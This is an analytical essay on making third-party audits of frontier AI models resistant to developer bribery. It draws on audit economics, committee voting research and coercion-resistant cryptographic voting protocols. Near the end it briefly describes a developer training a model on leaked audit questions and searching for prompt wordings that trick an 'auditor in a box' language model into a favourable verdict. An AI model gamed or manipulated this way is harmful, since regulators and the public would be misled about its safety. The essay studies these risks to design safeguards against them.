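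Newsom signed a second law, Assembly Bill 1405, on the same day. It requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits after that. Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The registry will have standards for auditors' independence, according to CIO Dive. How well those standards work will depend largely on whether they address who chooses the auditor. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime would fragment the rules. Newsom also asked experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

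All these schemes could fail the way Gujarat's did. Gujarat already had licensed private auditors, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing a licence when Duflo and colleagues found widespread false reporting. Competition made the audits worse, because the plants were the customers and many of them wanted a cheap report that showed compliance. Licensing can exclude incompetent verifiers, but a licensed verifier still has to please whoever hires it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A certificate that helps a developer in court could do that if the developer can shop around for it.

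### Pooled funds, random assignment and insurance

The simplest remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to pay the auditors from it. Anthropic has said that pooled funding would be better than paying its evaluators directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* bases its proposal on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler inspection. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators.

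A common fund stops a developer from withholding a fee. But if developers still choose which auditor the fund pays, the difference between $\rho_p$ and $\rho_f$ stays the same, and so does Ada's reason to be lenient. The fund would do more if it gave each auditor a fixed annual budget, because an auditor would then lose less when a developer stopped hiring her. METR already gets something similar from donations, but it still needs developers to give it access.

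Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. If a lottery decides who audits the next model, Ada's chance of getting the work is the same whether she passes or fails this one, so $\rho_p-\rho_f$ is zero and no amount of future business gives her a reason to be lenient. A developer could still obstruct an auditor it disliked, for example by answering questions slowly, so auditors would also need a right of access.

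Such a lottery would be harder to run in frontier AI than in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified to do much the same job. AI auditors are few and specialised. If only two organisations can judge whether a model helps people build biological weapons, the lottery can only choose between those two, and both will soon deal with the developer again. Participation would also have to be compulsory. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could in principle be closed for failing to submit an audit, about three plants in ten submitted nothing in a given year.

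The bonus for accuracy would be even harder to copy, because nobody can measure the true risk of a catastrophe and pay an AI auditor according to her error. A second auditor can only repeat parts of the work, such as a benchmark, whereas an engineer can return to a factory after ten days and measure the same chimney. Paying auditors to agree with one another instead would encourage them to give the expected answer.

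AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to judge the developer strictly even though the developer is its customer. This avoids the need for a lottery or a regulator that can recognise a good audit. The insurer also has a reason to watch its own assessors, because it pays for any harm that results from their leniency.

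The argument weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer has \$5 billion, and a release has a 1% chance of causing \$100 billion of damage. The expected damage is \$1 billion, but the insurer can lose only its \$5 billion, so its expected loss is \$50 million. On average, it would profit from any premium above that, even though the expected damage is twenty times larger. If an accident would cost \$1 billion, the insurer would bear the whole loss and have the right incentive. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than the rare catastrophes that worry many AI auditors most, unless the law requires far more capital or the government shares the risk and does some of the judging itself.

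None of these remedies stops a developer from hiring an auditor's staff. Suppose Ada earns \$200,000 a year and hopes for a job at the developer that pays \$800,000. Three years in that job would earn her an extra \$1.8 million. If an honest but harsh report lowers her chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, writing it costs her an expected \$180,000, even if a lottery assigned her the audit and a common fund pays her salary.

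A rule that barred auditors from joining a company for, say, two years after auditing it would make a job there a more distant and less certain reward. It would also make auditing a less attractive career. Few people have the skills to judge a frontier model, and a long ban might lead some of them to work for developers instead of becoming auditors.

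## Secret verdicts against accountable auditors

A receipt-free panel is meant to hide each auditor's verdict from the developer, but it also hides it from everyone else. A regulator who wants to strike off a dishonest auditor needs to know her verdict, as does a victim who wants to sue her or a client who wants to avoid her.

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes the usual case for naming evaluators. The company supplies experts to judge how AI models handle politics and breaking news, and it uses no anonymous raters. It argues that people who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to capture quietly. Forum AI is describing its own product, but the argument is reasonable, because an auditor can lose her reputation over a false pass only if people can connect the pass to her.

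### How a bribed auditor escapes

Suppose the developer bribes Ada and Ben to pass a model that should fail. Carla fails it, and the panel publishes only the majority verdict, a pass. A year later the model causes serious harm, and investigators ask who passed it. All three auditors say they voted to fail it. At most one is telling the truth, but in the second version of the toy protocol each of them can produce a proof. Ada can forge evidence that her entry on the board contains a fail, using the same secret key that would have let her deceive the developer.

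Statistics don't help the investigators much. Suppose they initially see a 5% chance that the developer bribed two randomly chosen panel members. An honest panel with 20% error rates would have passed this model 10.4% of the time, so the false certificate raises the chance of bribery to about 34%. Each auditor, including Carla, then has a 22% chance of being one of the guilty pair. If the verdicts were public, Carla would be cleared and the figure for Ada and Ben would rise to 30%, which might justify looking at their bank accounts, though it isn't proof. The wrong verdicts would also go on their records, and an honest auditor would wrongly pass three failing models in a row less than 1% of the time.

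The tallier could settle the matter by decrypting the three entries. Before it starts, the panel has to decide whether he may do so, and for whom.

Secrecy can also make auditors cheaper to bribe, because it reduces the risk of exposure, and part of $c$ is compensation for that risk. If $c$ is fixed, buying two members of a panel of three costs $2c$ when verdicts are visible and $2.5c$ when only the majority is public. But suppose Ada and Ben would each need \$100,000 to overcome their moral objections, and a visible false pass would also give each a 30% chance of losing \$1 million in fines and future earnings. With visible verdicts, $c$ is \$400,000 and the pair cost \$800,000. If secrecy removes the risk entirely, $c$ falls to \$100,000 and they cost \$250,000.

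The result reverses if the auditors are more scrupulous. If conscience accounts for \$900,000 and fear for \$100,000, the pair cost \$2 million with visible verdicts and \$2.25 million with secret ones. In general, secrecy makes a panel of three more expensive to bribe only if it removes less than a fifth of $c$. With a panel of nine, secrecy could remove up to 59% of $c$ before bribery became cheaper.

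Dal Bó also argues that public votes should make a committee more honest over time, because the public can remove the guilty members and keep the honest ones. If votes are secret and a bad proposal passes, the public can't tell who was responsible and replaces the whole committee with new people, who are as likely to be corrupt as anyone else. Suppose 30% of all auditors are corruptible. Replacing all three members at random leaves an average of 0.9 corruptible auditors on the panel, while replacing only Ada and Ben leaves 0.6.

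In Dal Bó's model, honest members always vote the right way, so one wrong vote identifies a corrupt member. But honest auditors make mistakes, and a regulator that dismissed everyone who ever passed an AI model that should have failed would lose some good auditors. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless the pressure from individual accountability is both strong and well informed. That condition is hard to meet in AI auditing, because years may go by before anyone learns that a pass was false.

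### Auditors who don't mind complying

Verdict-receipt-freeness guarantees that Ada can cheat the developer safely, but if she would rather pass the model, the same secrecy hides that from everyone else.

The definitions prevent bribery only when combined with the argument behind the secret ballot. A developer that can't check Ada's verdict can't reward her for complying, so she fails the model to avoid the cost $c$, and a developer that foresees this doesn't bribe her. Dal Bó quotes Charles Dodgson, the voting theorist better known as Lewis Carroll, who hoped in 1881 that the secret ballot had largely diminished the bribery once rampant in open elections.

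The argument holds only if $c$ is greater than zero. Some auditors may think the risks of AI are exaggerated, or that this model is safe enough whatever the test results. Such an auditor loses nothing by passing the model, so any small reason, such as a habit of keeping promises or the hope of another bribe, is enough to make her comply. The developer can therefore pay her in advance without checking that she complied.

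How much this matters depends on how many such auditors there are. Suppose the developer pays Ada and Ben in advance, and each independently has a 50% chance of being a willing seller. If either isn't, she or he keeps the money and fails the model. The developer gets its certificate for certain if both comply, and with a probability of 0.2 if only one does, since Carla may make a mistake:

$$0.5^2+2\times0.5\times0.5\times0.2=0.35$$

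Without bribes the chance was 0.104. If the certificate is worth \$10 million, the increase is worth about \$2.5 million to the developer, which could reasonably spend that much on bribes without any proof of compliance. If only 10% of auditors are willing sellers, the bribes lower the chance to 0.046, because the offer alerts two auditors who might otherwise have passed the model by mistake. The bribes make no difference when 20% of auditors are willing sellers, the same as the error rate. So the deterrence argument works against payment in advance as long as willing sellers are rarer than honest mistakes.

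Elections have willing vote sellers too, but a buyer usually has to find thousands of them, while a developer facing a panel of three auditors needs only two. Secrecy still makes bribery slightly harder, because a willing seller can't prove that she voted as promised last time. She can only point out that the panel passed the model, and an auditor who broke her promise could say the same.

### Correct votes and correct verdicts

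A voter's choice of candidate cannot be incorrect, so a voting protocol has done its job if it collects the choice, counts it and keeps it secret. The formal definitions therefore treat the votes $a$ and $c$ as interchangeable labels. Since the eighteenth century, when Condorcet asked how often a jury's majority would be right, economists have studied votes that can be mistaken, but the cryptographic definitions do not include any notion of a correct vote.

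The auditing versions also have this gap because their formulas do not depend on whether the model is dangerous. A proof of receipt-freeness therefore cannot show that a certificate is likely to be true.

An audit needs a separate property, which is again a new definition. Call a procedure *sound* to within $\varepsilon$ against $k$ bribed auditors if, whichever $k$ auditors the developer bribes,

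$$\Pr[\text{the panel passes the model and nobody detects the error by }T\mid\text{the model should fail}]\le\varepsilon$$

where $T$ is a deadline. A procedure can meet this condition by making false certificates rare or by catching them in time. For the panel of three with 20% error rates and no later checks, $\varepsilon$ is 0.104 if nobody takes a bribe, 0.36 if one auditor does and complies, and 1 if two do. If a later check catches 90% of false certificates before $T$, these figures fall to about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1.

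The deadline $T$ should depend on the danger. Six months may be soon enough if a company can withdraw a faulty model before it does much damage, but $T$ has to come before the release if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall. Soundness also has to be paired with a limit on how often the panel fails safe models, because a panel that failed every model would still satisfy soundness.

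Neither soundness nor receipt-freeness implies the other. If Ada, Ben and Carla use the second version of the toy protocol but decide their verdicts by tossing coins, the cryptography still hides who voted which way, but the panel passes half of all dangerous models. Now suppose that three auditors sign public reports, and that before any release a government laboratory repeats the whole audit and catches 99% of false passes. If the developer can't bribe the laboratory, this procedure is sound to within 0.01 even when all three auditors are corrupt. It isn't receipt-free, because the developer can read the verdicts in the reports.

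### Open and closed committees

*Committees and special interests* (Felgenhauer and Grüner, 2003) examines whether expert committees should vote openly when outsiders are trying to influence them. It identifies a problem with open voting that gets worse as a committee grows. A member who sells her vote in an open committee collects the benefit whether or not her vote is decisive, but she does harm only if it is. Her vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger committee, so she has less reason to worry about the consequences of selling it. In a closed committee, both the benefit and the harm arise only when her vote is decisive, so adding members doesn't have this effect.

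Secret verdicts can greatly increase the bribe a developer has to offer. Suppose Ada, an auditor, cares only about whether a dangerous model gets released, which she would pay \$1 million to prevent. On a panel of three, her vote is decisive 32% of the time, so voting to pass the model costs her an expected \$320,000. On a panel of nine, it is decisive 4.6% of the time, and the expected cost is \$46,000. If verdicts are visible, the developer can buy her vote for those sums. If they are secret and the developer pays only if the model is released, it has to promise her \$1 million on either panel.

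Felgenhauer and Grüner conclude that in some cases a larger committee helps only if it meets in private. In the journal version, *Committees and Special Interests* (2008), they also find that when all the outside influence comes from one side, more capable members don't always lead to better decisions.

In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) models committee members who want to look competent, with no briber. When only the group's decision is public, outsiders judge each member by it, and members tend to vote the way the rules already lean. For example, if a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Open voting removes this effect, but Levy also finds that secret voting with the right rule can produce better decisions than open voting. This suggests that a panel of auditors who vote secretly should fail a model by default.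 If a model passed unless most of them objected, those who wanted to look competent might object too rarely.

Fear of blame can also improve decisions. In *Social pressure, transparency, and voting in committees*, Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) study members who worry that observers with a stake in the outcome will blame them for an unfavourable vote. They find a case for public voting when this fear is too weak and for secret voting when it is too strong. The fear is probably too strong for an auditor whose whole income depends on a few developers, which favours secret verdicts.

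An earlier paper by Name-Correa and Yildirim, *A Capture Theory of Committees* (2016), considers how to deter a briber who never sees the votes and pays based on the committee's decision. Every member must approve the project, so the briber has to win over all of them. In one example, a committee needs five members to make bribery unprofitable. Three are enough if the briber knows the size of the committee but not who is on it, and there are between nine and twelve possible members. Hiding the membership would be difficult in an AI audit because the developer has to give the auditors access.

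The other remedy is to make members justify an approval. The worse the project, the harder it is to defend, so a corrupt member demands a larger bribe. In the same example, three members are again enough if defending a bad project is three times as bad for each of them as the harm it does them. Under a unanimity rule, a panel could publish the reasons for every pass without weakening receipt-freeness. Written reasons reveal how a member voted, but an approval already tells the developer that everyone voted for it.

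### Deniability for whistleblowers

The secret panel hides an auditor's verdict from both allies and adversaries. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) examines an arrangement that hides an informant's report only from the wrongdoer, while the authority knows what it said. The authority has to limit how closely its response follows the reports, because otherwise the wrongdoer could tell who had informed, and people would stop reporting.

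Suppose Ada can tell a regulator about a dangerous test result, and the developer threatens to sue her if an inspection follows. The lawsuit would cost the developer \$2 million. But if the regulator inspects only after a report, the threat costs the developer nothing, because Ada keeps quiet, no inspection takes place, and the developer never has to sue.

Suppose the regulator inspects after 80% of reports and in 20% of cases without a report. Even if Ada keeps quiet, inspectors will arrive 20% of the time, and the developer must then sue an obedient auditor or drop its threat. Keeping the threat credible therefore costs the developer an average of \$400,000. The threat also frightens Ada less, because reporting now raises her chance of being sued from 20% to 80%, rather than from zero to certainty. If the developer thought she was equally likely to report or keep quiet, an inspection should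 make it 80% sure that she reported, whereas before it would have been certain.

In voting terms, the regulator has reduced δ from 1 to 0.6. The voter's cheating process $V'$ also gives deniability, but there Alice creates the doubt herself by handing over false evidence, and the officials count her real vote. Ada tells no lies when responses are blurred, because the regulator creates the doubt by being unreliable. The random inspections serve the same purpose as Bob, the counterbalancing voter, because they supply an innocent explanation for what the developer sees.

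That explanation requires the regulator to ignore one report in five and inspect some developers for no reason, whereas $V'$ doesn't distort the count at all. The advantage is that the regulator knows what Ada reported and can hold her accountable for it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can even use unverifiable reports to judge how well its policy is working, if it accounts for how the policy affects what people are willing to say.

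### Telling a regulator, waiting, and checking at random

The same separation is possible on a panel. The tallier could publish the majority verdict and give a regulator each auditor's verdict and reasons. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. That body would be a natural recipient of the individual verdicts and reasons. They also suggest sending full reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, but a panel trying to hide its verdicts from the developer could not send them to the developer's board or executives.

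If the regulator keeps its files secure, the developer learns nothing extra when the certificate appears, but it may learn a good deal later, when the regulator acts. Suppose the certificate turns out to be false and the regulator strikes off Ben but not Ada. The developer can infer that Ben kept his bargain and Ada didn't. Ben's disciplinary notice therefore serves as a receipt, and the developer could have promised in advance to reward any auditor who received such a notice. A leak of the regulator's files would be worse. Dal Bó notes that if a briber has a spy who can see secret votes, it is better to make the votes public so that everyone else can see them too.

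The regulator might hope to spot corrupt panels from the vote count. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in Talmudic law, under which a unanimous conviction acquitted the accused. Dewan argues that a controlled court will convict unanimously whatever the evidence, so a single dissent is a sign that the judges were free. Suppose honest auditors are right 80% of the time, and 20% of three-auditor panels are corrupt and always pass the model 3–0. A 2–1 pass is then four times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, while a 3–0 pass is only about three times as likely.

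This reasoning fails against a developer that buys only the votes it needs. If Ada and Ben are bribed and Carla is honest, a failing model passes 2–1 in 80% of cases, and the regulator would consider the split vote more trustworthy. Dewan makes the same exception for courts packed with a loyal majority, where dissent continues but doesn't change the rulings.

Another compromise is to publish the individual verdicts after a delay of, say, ten years. The developer can still promise to pay when the record opens. If Ada discounts the future at the same rate as the developer, the delay doesn't protect the panel at all, because the developer can promise a larger, later payment at the same present cost of $c$ for each auditor. That is less than the $1.25c$ each that it would spend by paying for the result. But if Ada discounts at 12.5% a year and the developer at 10%, waiting ten years raises the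 present cost to about $1.25c$, and a more impatient auditor would raise it further. Ada might also doubt that the developer will still exist in ten years to pay her.

Victims have to wait as long as the briber does for the record to open. A panel could shorten their wait by opening it as soon as someone shows that a certificate was false. A dishonest developer would then learn who had obeyed it only after losing the certificate, and Ada would collect any bribe at about the time she began to face consequences for her verdict.

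The remaining option is to keep individual verdicts secret permanently. A regulator re-audits some certificates at random and, if one is false, fines every member of the panel. The developer learns only that the certificate was false, which it already knew.

Suppose the regulator re-audits 20% of certificates, always finds the truth, and fines each auditor \$1 million for a false one. Ada and Ben now expect to lose \$200,000 each if their false certificate appears, so the developer has to promise each of them that much more. The total it promises rises from $2.5c$ to $2.5c$ plus \$400,000. The increase doesn't depend on $c$, so it deters willing sellers too. An auditor who would have passed the model for nothing now has a reason to take the developer's money and fail it.

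Such re-audits are a weak way to catch false certificates, because 80% would escape and a fully bribed panel would have a soundness error of 0.8. The backchecks in Gujarat also covered a random 20%, but they sampled individual readings, so every auditor could expect some of theirs to be checked.

Collective fines also punish honest auditors. Even without bribery, if each auditor had a 20% error rate, the fines would cost each panel member an average of \$20,800 for every model examined that should fail. That might scare off good auditors or lead them to fail models that are safe. Carla has the strongest complaint, because she has to pay even though she failed the model. She would want to prove to the regulator how she voted, but a bribed auditor could use the same kind of proof to show the developer his vote. The tallier could avoid this by telling the regulator privately that Carla dissented,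 but Carla would then have to pretend to pay the fine, since the developer could otherwise work out her verdict from who was excused.

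## Audit designs that could satisfy a definition

The toy panel protects Ada only if she has a private channel to the tallier and can keep the developer from seeing what she sends. Four other designs relax or replace these conditions, but each requires trusting someone or something new.

| Design | What the developer sees | What could hold | What people must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous panel chosen by lottery | The tests and the majority result, but not who is on the panel | The result-based definition | The body that runs the lottery |
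| Fake credentials | Encrypted verdicts without names | Coercion-resistance, apart from a small δ | The registrar and most of the talliers |
| Replaceable verdicts | Encrypted messages, some of which cancel others | Receipt-freeness | The coordinator who decrypts them |
| Tests in sealed hardware | A fingerprint of the tests, and the result | No verdict definition, because no auditor gives a verdict | The hardware maker and whoever chooses the tests |

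The ways of adapting these designs to auditors, and the calculations about them, are new derivations.

### An anonymous panel chosen by lottery

Suppose a public body keeps a pool of 30 accredited auditors, picks three at random for each model and publishes only the majority verdict. The developer knows who is in the pool but not who is on the panel. If it bribes two members of the pool, the chance that both are on the panel is 0.7%.

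The developer could instead bribe half the pool. With the usual 20% error rate, promising each of these 15 auditors about $2c$ if the model passes is enough to make those on the panel comply. The model then passes about 65% of the time, and the developer expects to pay about $20c$, mostly to auditors who were not on the panel. If it knew who was on the panel, it could guarantee a pass for $2.5c$.

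This protection disappears if Ada can prove that she is on the panel. The developer could then advertise its offer and wait for two auditors to arrive with their letters of appointment. The lottery therefore needs a kind of receipt-freeness too. Let $P$ be the process of an auditor on the panel and $I$ that of one who isn't. For Ada and another pool member, Dan, there must be a process $I'$ such that

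$$S[P_{Ada}^{ch}\mid I_{Dan}]\approx S[I'_{Ada}\mid P_{Dan}]$$

On the left, Ada is on the panel and gives the developer her secrets. On the right, Dan is on the panel and Ada only pretends to be. If the developer can't tell the two cases apart, all 30 auditors can claim the bribe.

A designated-verifier proof of appointment would stop the letter from being a receipt, but Ada can identify herself more simply by telling the developer that she will ask its model for the capital of Mongolia at noon. The developer can then watch for the question on its servers. Preventing this would require letting every member of the pool send the model questions, whether or not they were on the panel.

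Anonymity is also hard to combine with thorough testing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors need to do more than question a model and read its answers. They describe several levels of access, up to full access to the model's internals. The level they call "de facto white-box" fits an anonymous panel best. It lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly, but not copy its parameters. The public body could remove the auditors' names from their requests before relaying them.

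Tlaie and Farrell also recommend non-disclosure agreements and accreditation, which everyone in the pool could complete in advance. But on-site work would reveal who the auditors were. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the best format, though not yet feasible in 2025, and METR now does it at Anthropic.

As a compromise, a named team could collect the evidence on site and an anonymous panel could read it and vote. The developer might then bribe the investigators to leave something out, though they would at least have to sign their work. The developer would also have to let more people read its secrets. The pool of qualified experts may be too small to keep the panel anonymous. If only six people can judge a certain danger and three of them are on the panel, a developer that bribes two of the six at random will reach two panel members 20% of the time.

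### Fake credentials

An auditor whose identity the developer knows can still hide which verdict is hers. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2013), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, describe a protocol in which a voter can give a coercer a false credential that looks exactly like a real one. Adapted for auditors, it has three stages:

1. **Registration.** Before the audit, a registrar gives Ada a long random number, her credential, over a channel that nobody can tap. He publishes an encrypted copy of it beside her name.
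2. **Submission.** Ada encrypts her credential and her verdict and posts both anonymously on a public board. She adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the credential and that the verdict is a pass or a fail, but reveals nothing else.
3. **Tallying.** Several talliers check the proofs, remove duplicates, and shuffle and re-encrypt the entries. They compare each encrypted credential with the registrar's list, using a test that reveals only whether two encrypted messages have the same content. They discard entries that match nothing on the list and decrypt the other verdicts.

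If the developer demands Ada's credential, she makes up another random number and hands that over. The developer can use it to submit a pass, but the talliers will discard the entry without revealing whose it was. Ada submits a fail with her real credential. She can also submit a fail if the developer orders her to submit nothing. In the toy protocol she couldn't do this undetected, because her entry appeared beside her name.

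A fake credential is harder to hide on a small panel. Juels and colleagues warn that the coercer learns how many entries had bad credentials. With three auditors and no other entries, one discarded entry proves that Ada cheated. They propose adding dummy entries. If the talliers add between 0 and 9 dummies, with each number equally likely, the count of discarded entries adds at most 0.1 to δ. If they add between 0 and 99, again with each number equally likely, it adds at most 0.01.

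Juels and colleagues also consider a coercer who orders a voter to abstain and knows that the other hundred voters will all vote. If the tally shows 101 votes, he knows that she disobeyed. A developer facing a panel is always in this position, because every auditor has to deliver a verdict. The talliers would therefore have to conceal how many valid verdicts they counted, which the original protocol doesn't do.

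Free text can also reveal whether someone followed a coercer's or briber's instructions. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes because a coercer can order a voter to write in a meaningless string and then look for it in the results. A developer could likewise ask an auditor to include an odd phrase in their published reasons and then look for it.

The protocol was too slow for large elections because the talliers' work grows with the square of the number of voters, but this is no obstacle for a panel of three. Registration is the larger problem. A registrar who leaked Ada's credential would let the developer vote in her place, and a recording of her registration would show which credential was real. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) examines a system in which voters create real and fake credentials in a booth, and compares the danger of recording devices there to that of ballot selfies.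 Voters can reuse their credentials in later elections, so an auditor might need only one visit to the booth for several audits.

### An auditor approached midway

Ada can fake a credential only if she already has a real one. The Loki voting protocol tried to do without credentials. The voter's secret is instead the list of entries in her public voting record that she cast freely. If coerced, she gives a false list, and a trusted server detects the error and skips the coerced vote.

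In one of the attacks that Qiao and colleagues found, the coercer guesses this history. If voters behaved as they did in Estonia's 2021 local election, when about 95% of online voters cast only one online ballot, a coercer with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80% of the time.

Their April 2026 paper also proves a more general result about protocols in which a voter can vote again, her last valid vote counts, and some signal in each ballot shows whether she cast it freely. No such protocol can protect her from last-minute coercion unless she and the authorities agree on a secret beforehand. The proof has two cases. If overriding an earlier vote is easy, the coercer votes after her. If it is hard, he votes before her and she can't undo it.

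Suppose the developer approaches Ada six weeks into a ten-week audit and demands her password and signing key. If the panel has no other way to recognise her, the developer can act as her. It can submit a passing verdict a minute before the deadline or, if first verdicts are hard to replace, immediately. Sending her a new secret online wouldn't help, because the developer can now read her messages. She needs to have received a secret when she was appointed, or to deliver her verdict in person.

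Even with a secret credential, an auditor needs one private moment to use it. A voter may already know whom she supports and can vote before the coercer arrives, but an auditor approached midway may not have reached a verdict. To address this, every auditor could file a provisional fail at the start, which would stand until she replaced it using her real credential. A developer that then watched her constantly could stop her from passing the model but couldn't pass it for her. The drawback is that an auditor who fell ill might block a safe model because her provisional fail would stand.

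Qiao and colleagues repair Loki by giving voters random credentials and having the server add a decoy ballot whenever a voter doesn't vote in a given interval. Their version is faster than the credential protocol they compare it with, but the server sees the credentials. In Juels and colleagues' protocol, the talliers compare credentials without decrypting them. A panel has few verdicts to count, so it has little reason to accept this extra risk for speed.

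### Verdicts that another message can cancel

Another approach lets Ada prove what she submitted but not that it counted. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed it in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (MACI). Each voter registers a public key and posts encrypted messages on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can erase. A message can contain a vote or replace the voter's key with a new one. An operator decrypts the messages and ignores any signed with a key that is no longer valid.

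Suppose Ada secretly replaces her key on Monday. On Friday she signs a pass with her old key, posts it, and proves to the developer that the message contains a pass. The proof is genuine, but the message has no effect. She submits a fail with her new key. The developer can't rule this out, because it can't read Monday's message.

The current software instead processes messages in reverse order, and a voter can cancel all her earlier votes with a final message (ctrlc03, 2025, *MACI research problems*). Ada could therefore show the developer a real pass and cancel it afterwards.

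If the developer demands Ada's key, she can also hand over one she has already replaced, which works as a fake credential. If she hands over her current key, she and the developer can race to replace it. The original proposal gives the vote buyer a 50% chance of winning that race. It also requires a deposit that anyone with the key can take, to discourage voters from sharing keys.

With three auditors, the number of messages could expose Ada. If the blockchain holds only three, one from each auditor, nobody has cancelled anything. The auditors' software could prevent this by posting one message a day for each of them, usually an empty one.

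MACI depends on the operator, now called the coordinator, to keep the votes secret. According to ctrlc03, the coordinator can read every vote, collude with a briber or refuse to finish the count, but can't leave out votes or publish a false result, because he has to prove that he processed every message correctly. Such a proof would suit a panel that publishes only its majority decision, since the coordinator could prove which side had the majority without publishing the count. PSE, which develops MACI, describes the coordinator's powers as a long-standing problem.

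The developer might therefore bribe the coordinator to reveal the verdicts. On a panel of three, seeing them lowers the price of a guaranteed pass from $2.5c$ to $2c$, so the information is worth at most $0.5c$. On a panel of nine, the price falls from $12.2c$ to $5c$, so it is worth up to $7.2c$. Larger panels resist bribery better, but they also give the developer more reason to bribe the coordinator.

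The MACI team has considered dividing the coordinator's role. If several parties had to cooperate to decrypt anything, the developer could read the votes only by corrupting enough of them. If several coordinators could each decrypt everything, the count would be less likely to stall, but the developer would need to bribe only one of them.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

The remaining design removes the human verdict. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without the computer's owner reading or changing it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program it ran.

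Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to let an auditor test a model that she can't see with questions that the developer can't see. The audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
2. The auditor sends these to the sealed hardware in encrypted form, and the developer sends its model.
3. The hardware runs the tests and produces a single overall result.
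4. It publishes an attestation in a public log, which connects the result to fingerprints of the model and the tests. A fingerprint here is a hash, a short code that in practice matches only one file.

Users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. This guards against a developer that submits a safe model for audit and releases a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues built a working version and tested it on a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Processing 100,000 tokens in the sealed hardware cost \$5.80, compared with 12 cents for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and took about a hundred times as long. They expected sealed graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

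The program calculates the verdict, so no auditor can sell it, but someone still has to choose the program. A developer could pay Ada to pick easy tests, or to send the developer the questions so that it can train the model to answer them. The attestation would make the second bribe easier to enforce, because the developer could verify that Ada sent the real questions by computing their fingerprint and comparing it with the one in the log.

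The hardware could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into the fingerprint and giving that number only to the regulator. The regulator could still check which tests ran, but Ada could give the developer false questions without the fingerprint exposing her. The score might still expose her, since the developer would expect a model trained on the real questions to do suspiciously well. Publishing only whether the model passed would reveal less. Another option is for three auditors to each supply a set of tests, all of which the model must pass. The developer would then have to corrupt all three, as with a panel that must be unanimous.

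The proposed "auditor in a box" would put a language model inside the sealed hardware to judge evidence that a fixed benchmark can't. The developer and the auditor would first agree on the model's instructions and on what it may reveal, perhaps only a yes or no. The model could read confidential records without passing them on, and an outside auditor could return periodically with new questions.

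A bribe is of no use to the model in the box, but the developer could still bribe the person who writes its questions. The developer has to approve the instructions, so it can check whether she kept a promise to ask easy questions. If the model's weights are public, the developer may not need to bribe her, because it can test wordings on its own copy until it finds one that tricks the model into giving the answer the developer wants.

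Both designs also depend on the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack sealed hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. That makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because one broken system is enough to expose the model or the tests.

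Similar hardware can also help vote-buyers check that voters complied. *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* lists this among the problems that it doesn't solve.

### Checking the toy protocol in ProVerif

A design can contain a mistake in its messages even if its people and hardware are trustworthy. ProVerif, the program that Backes and colleagues used, could look for such mistakes in the protocol for Ada, Ben and Carla, but nobody appears to have done this yet.

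The analyst would first have to write Ada's deceptive process $A'$, because ProVerif checks a strategy for deceiving the developer but doesn't generate one. She would then write the definition's two panels as one program, using $choice[M,N]$ wherever they differ to mean $M$ in the left-hand panel and $N$ in the right-hand one. Ada encrypts $choice[pass,fail]$ and Ben encrypts $choice[fail,pass]$.

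ProVerif doesn't test observational equivalence directly. It tests a stricter condition called diff-equivalence, under which the two versions must match part by part as they run. Smyth notes that this often fails even when observational equivalence holds. Suppose the tallier publishes Ada's and Ben's decrypted verdicts side by side, without names and in no fixed order:

$$out(c,choice[pass,fail])\mid out(c,choice[fail,pass])$$

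An observer sees one pass and one fail in either version, so he can't tell them apart. But ProVerif compares the first output on the left with the first on the right, finds a pass and a fail, and can't prove the equivalence. The analyst can help by swapping the two outputs in the right-hand version:

$$out(c,choice[pass,pass])\mid out(c,choice[fail,fail])$$

Delaune, Ryan and Smyth introduced a general way of swapping data between parallel processes so that each part matches. Backes and colleagues had to make a similar swap by hand, exchanging the credentials that different copies of the tallier processed.

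A panel that publishes only its majority should be easier to check. The analyst can define a function $maj$ with the equations

$$maj(pass,pass,x)=maj(pass,x,pass)=maj(x,pass,pass)=pass$$

and three more for a fail. When Ada and Ben exchange verdicts, the result is Carla's verdict in both versions, so the published result needs no swap. The same function works for the result-based condition, in which only Ada's verdict changes.

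ProVerif should also find the flaw in the first version of the toy protocol, where Ada's random number is a receipt. But a failed proof doesn't always mean that a protocol is insecure. Baelde's *Protocol Equivalences* explains that ProVerif may run forever or report an attack that couldn't happen, but that when it reports that a protocol is secure, the protocol is secure within the model.

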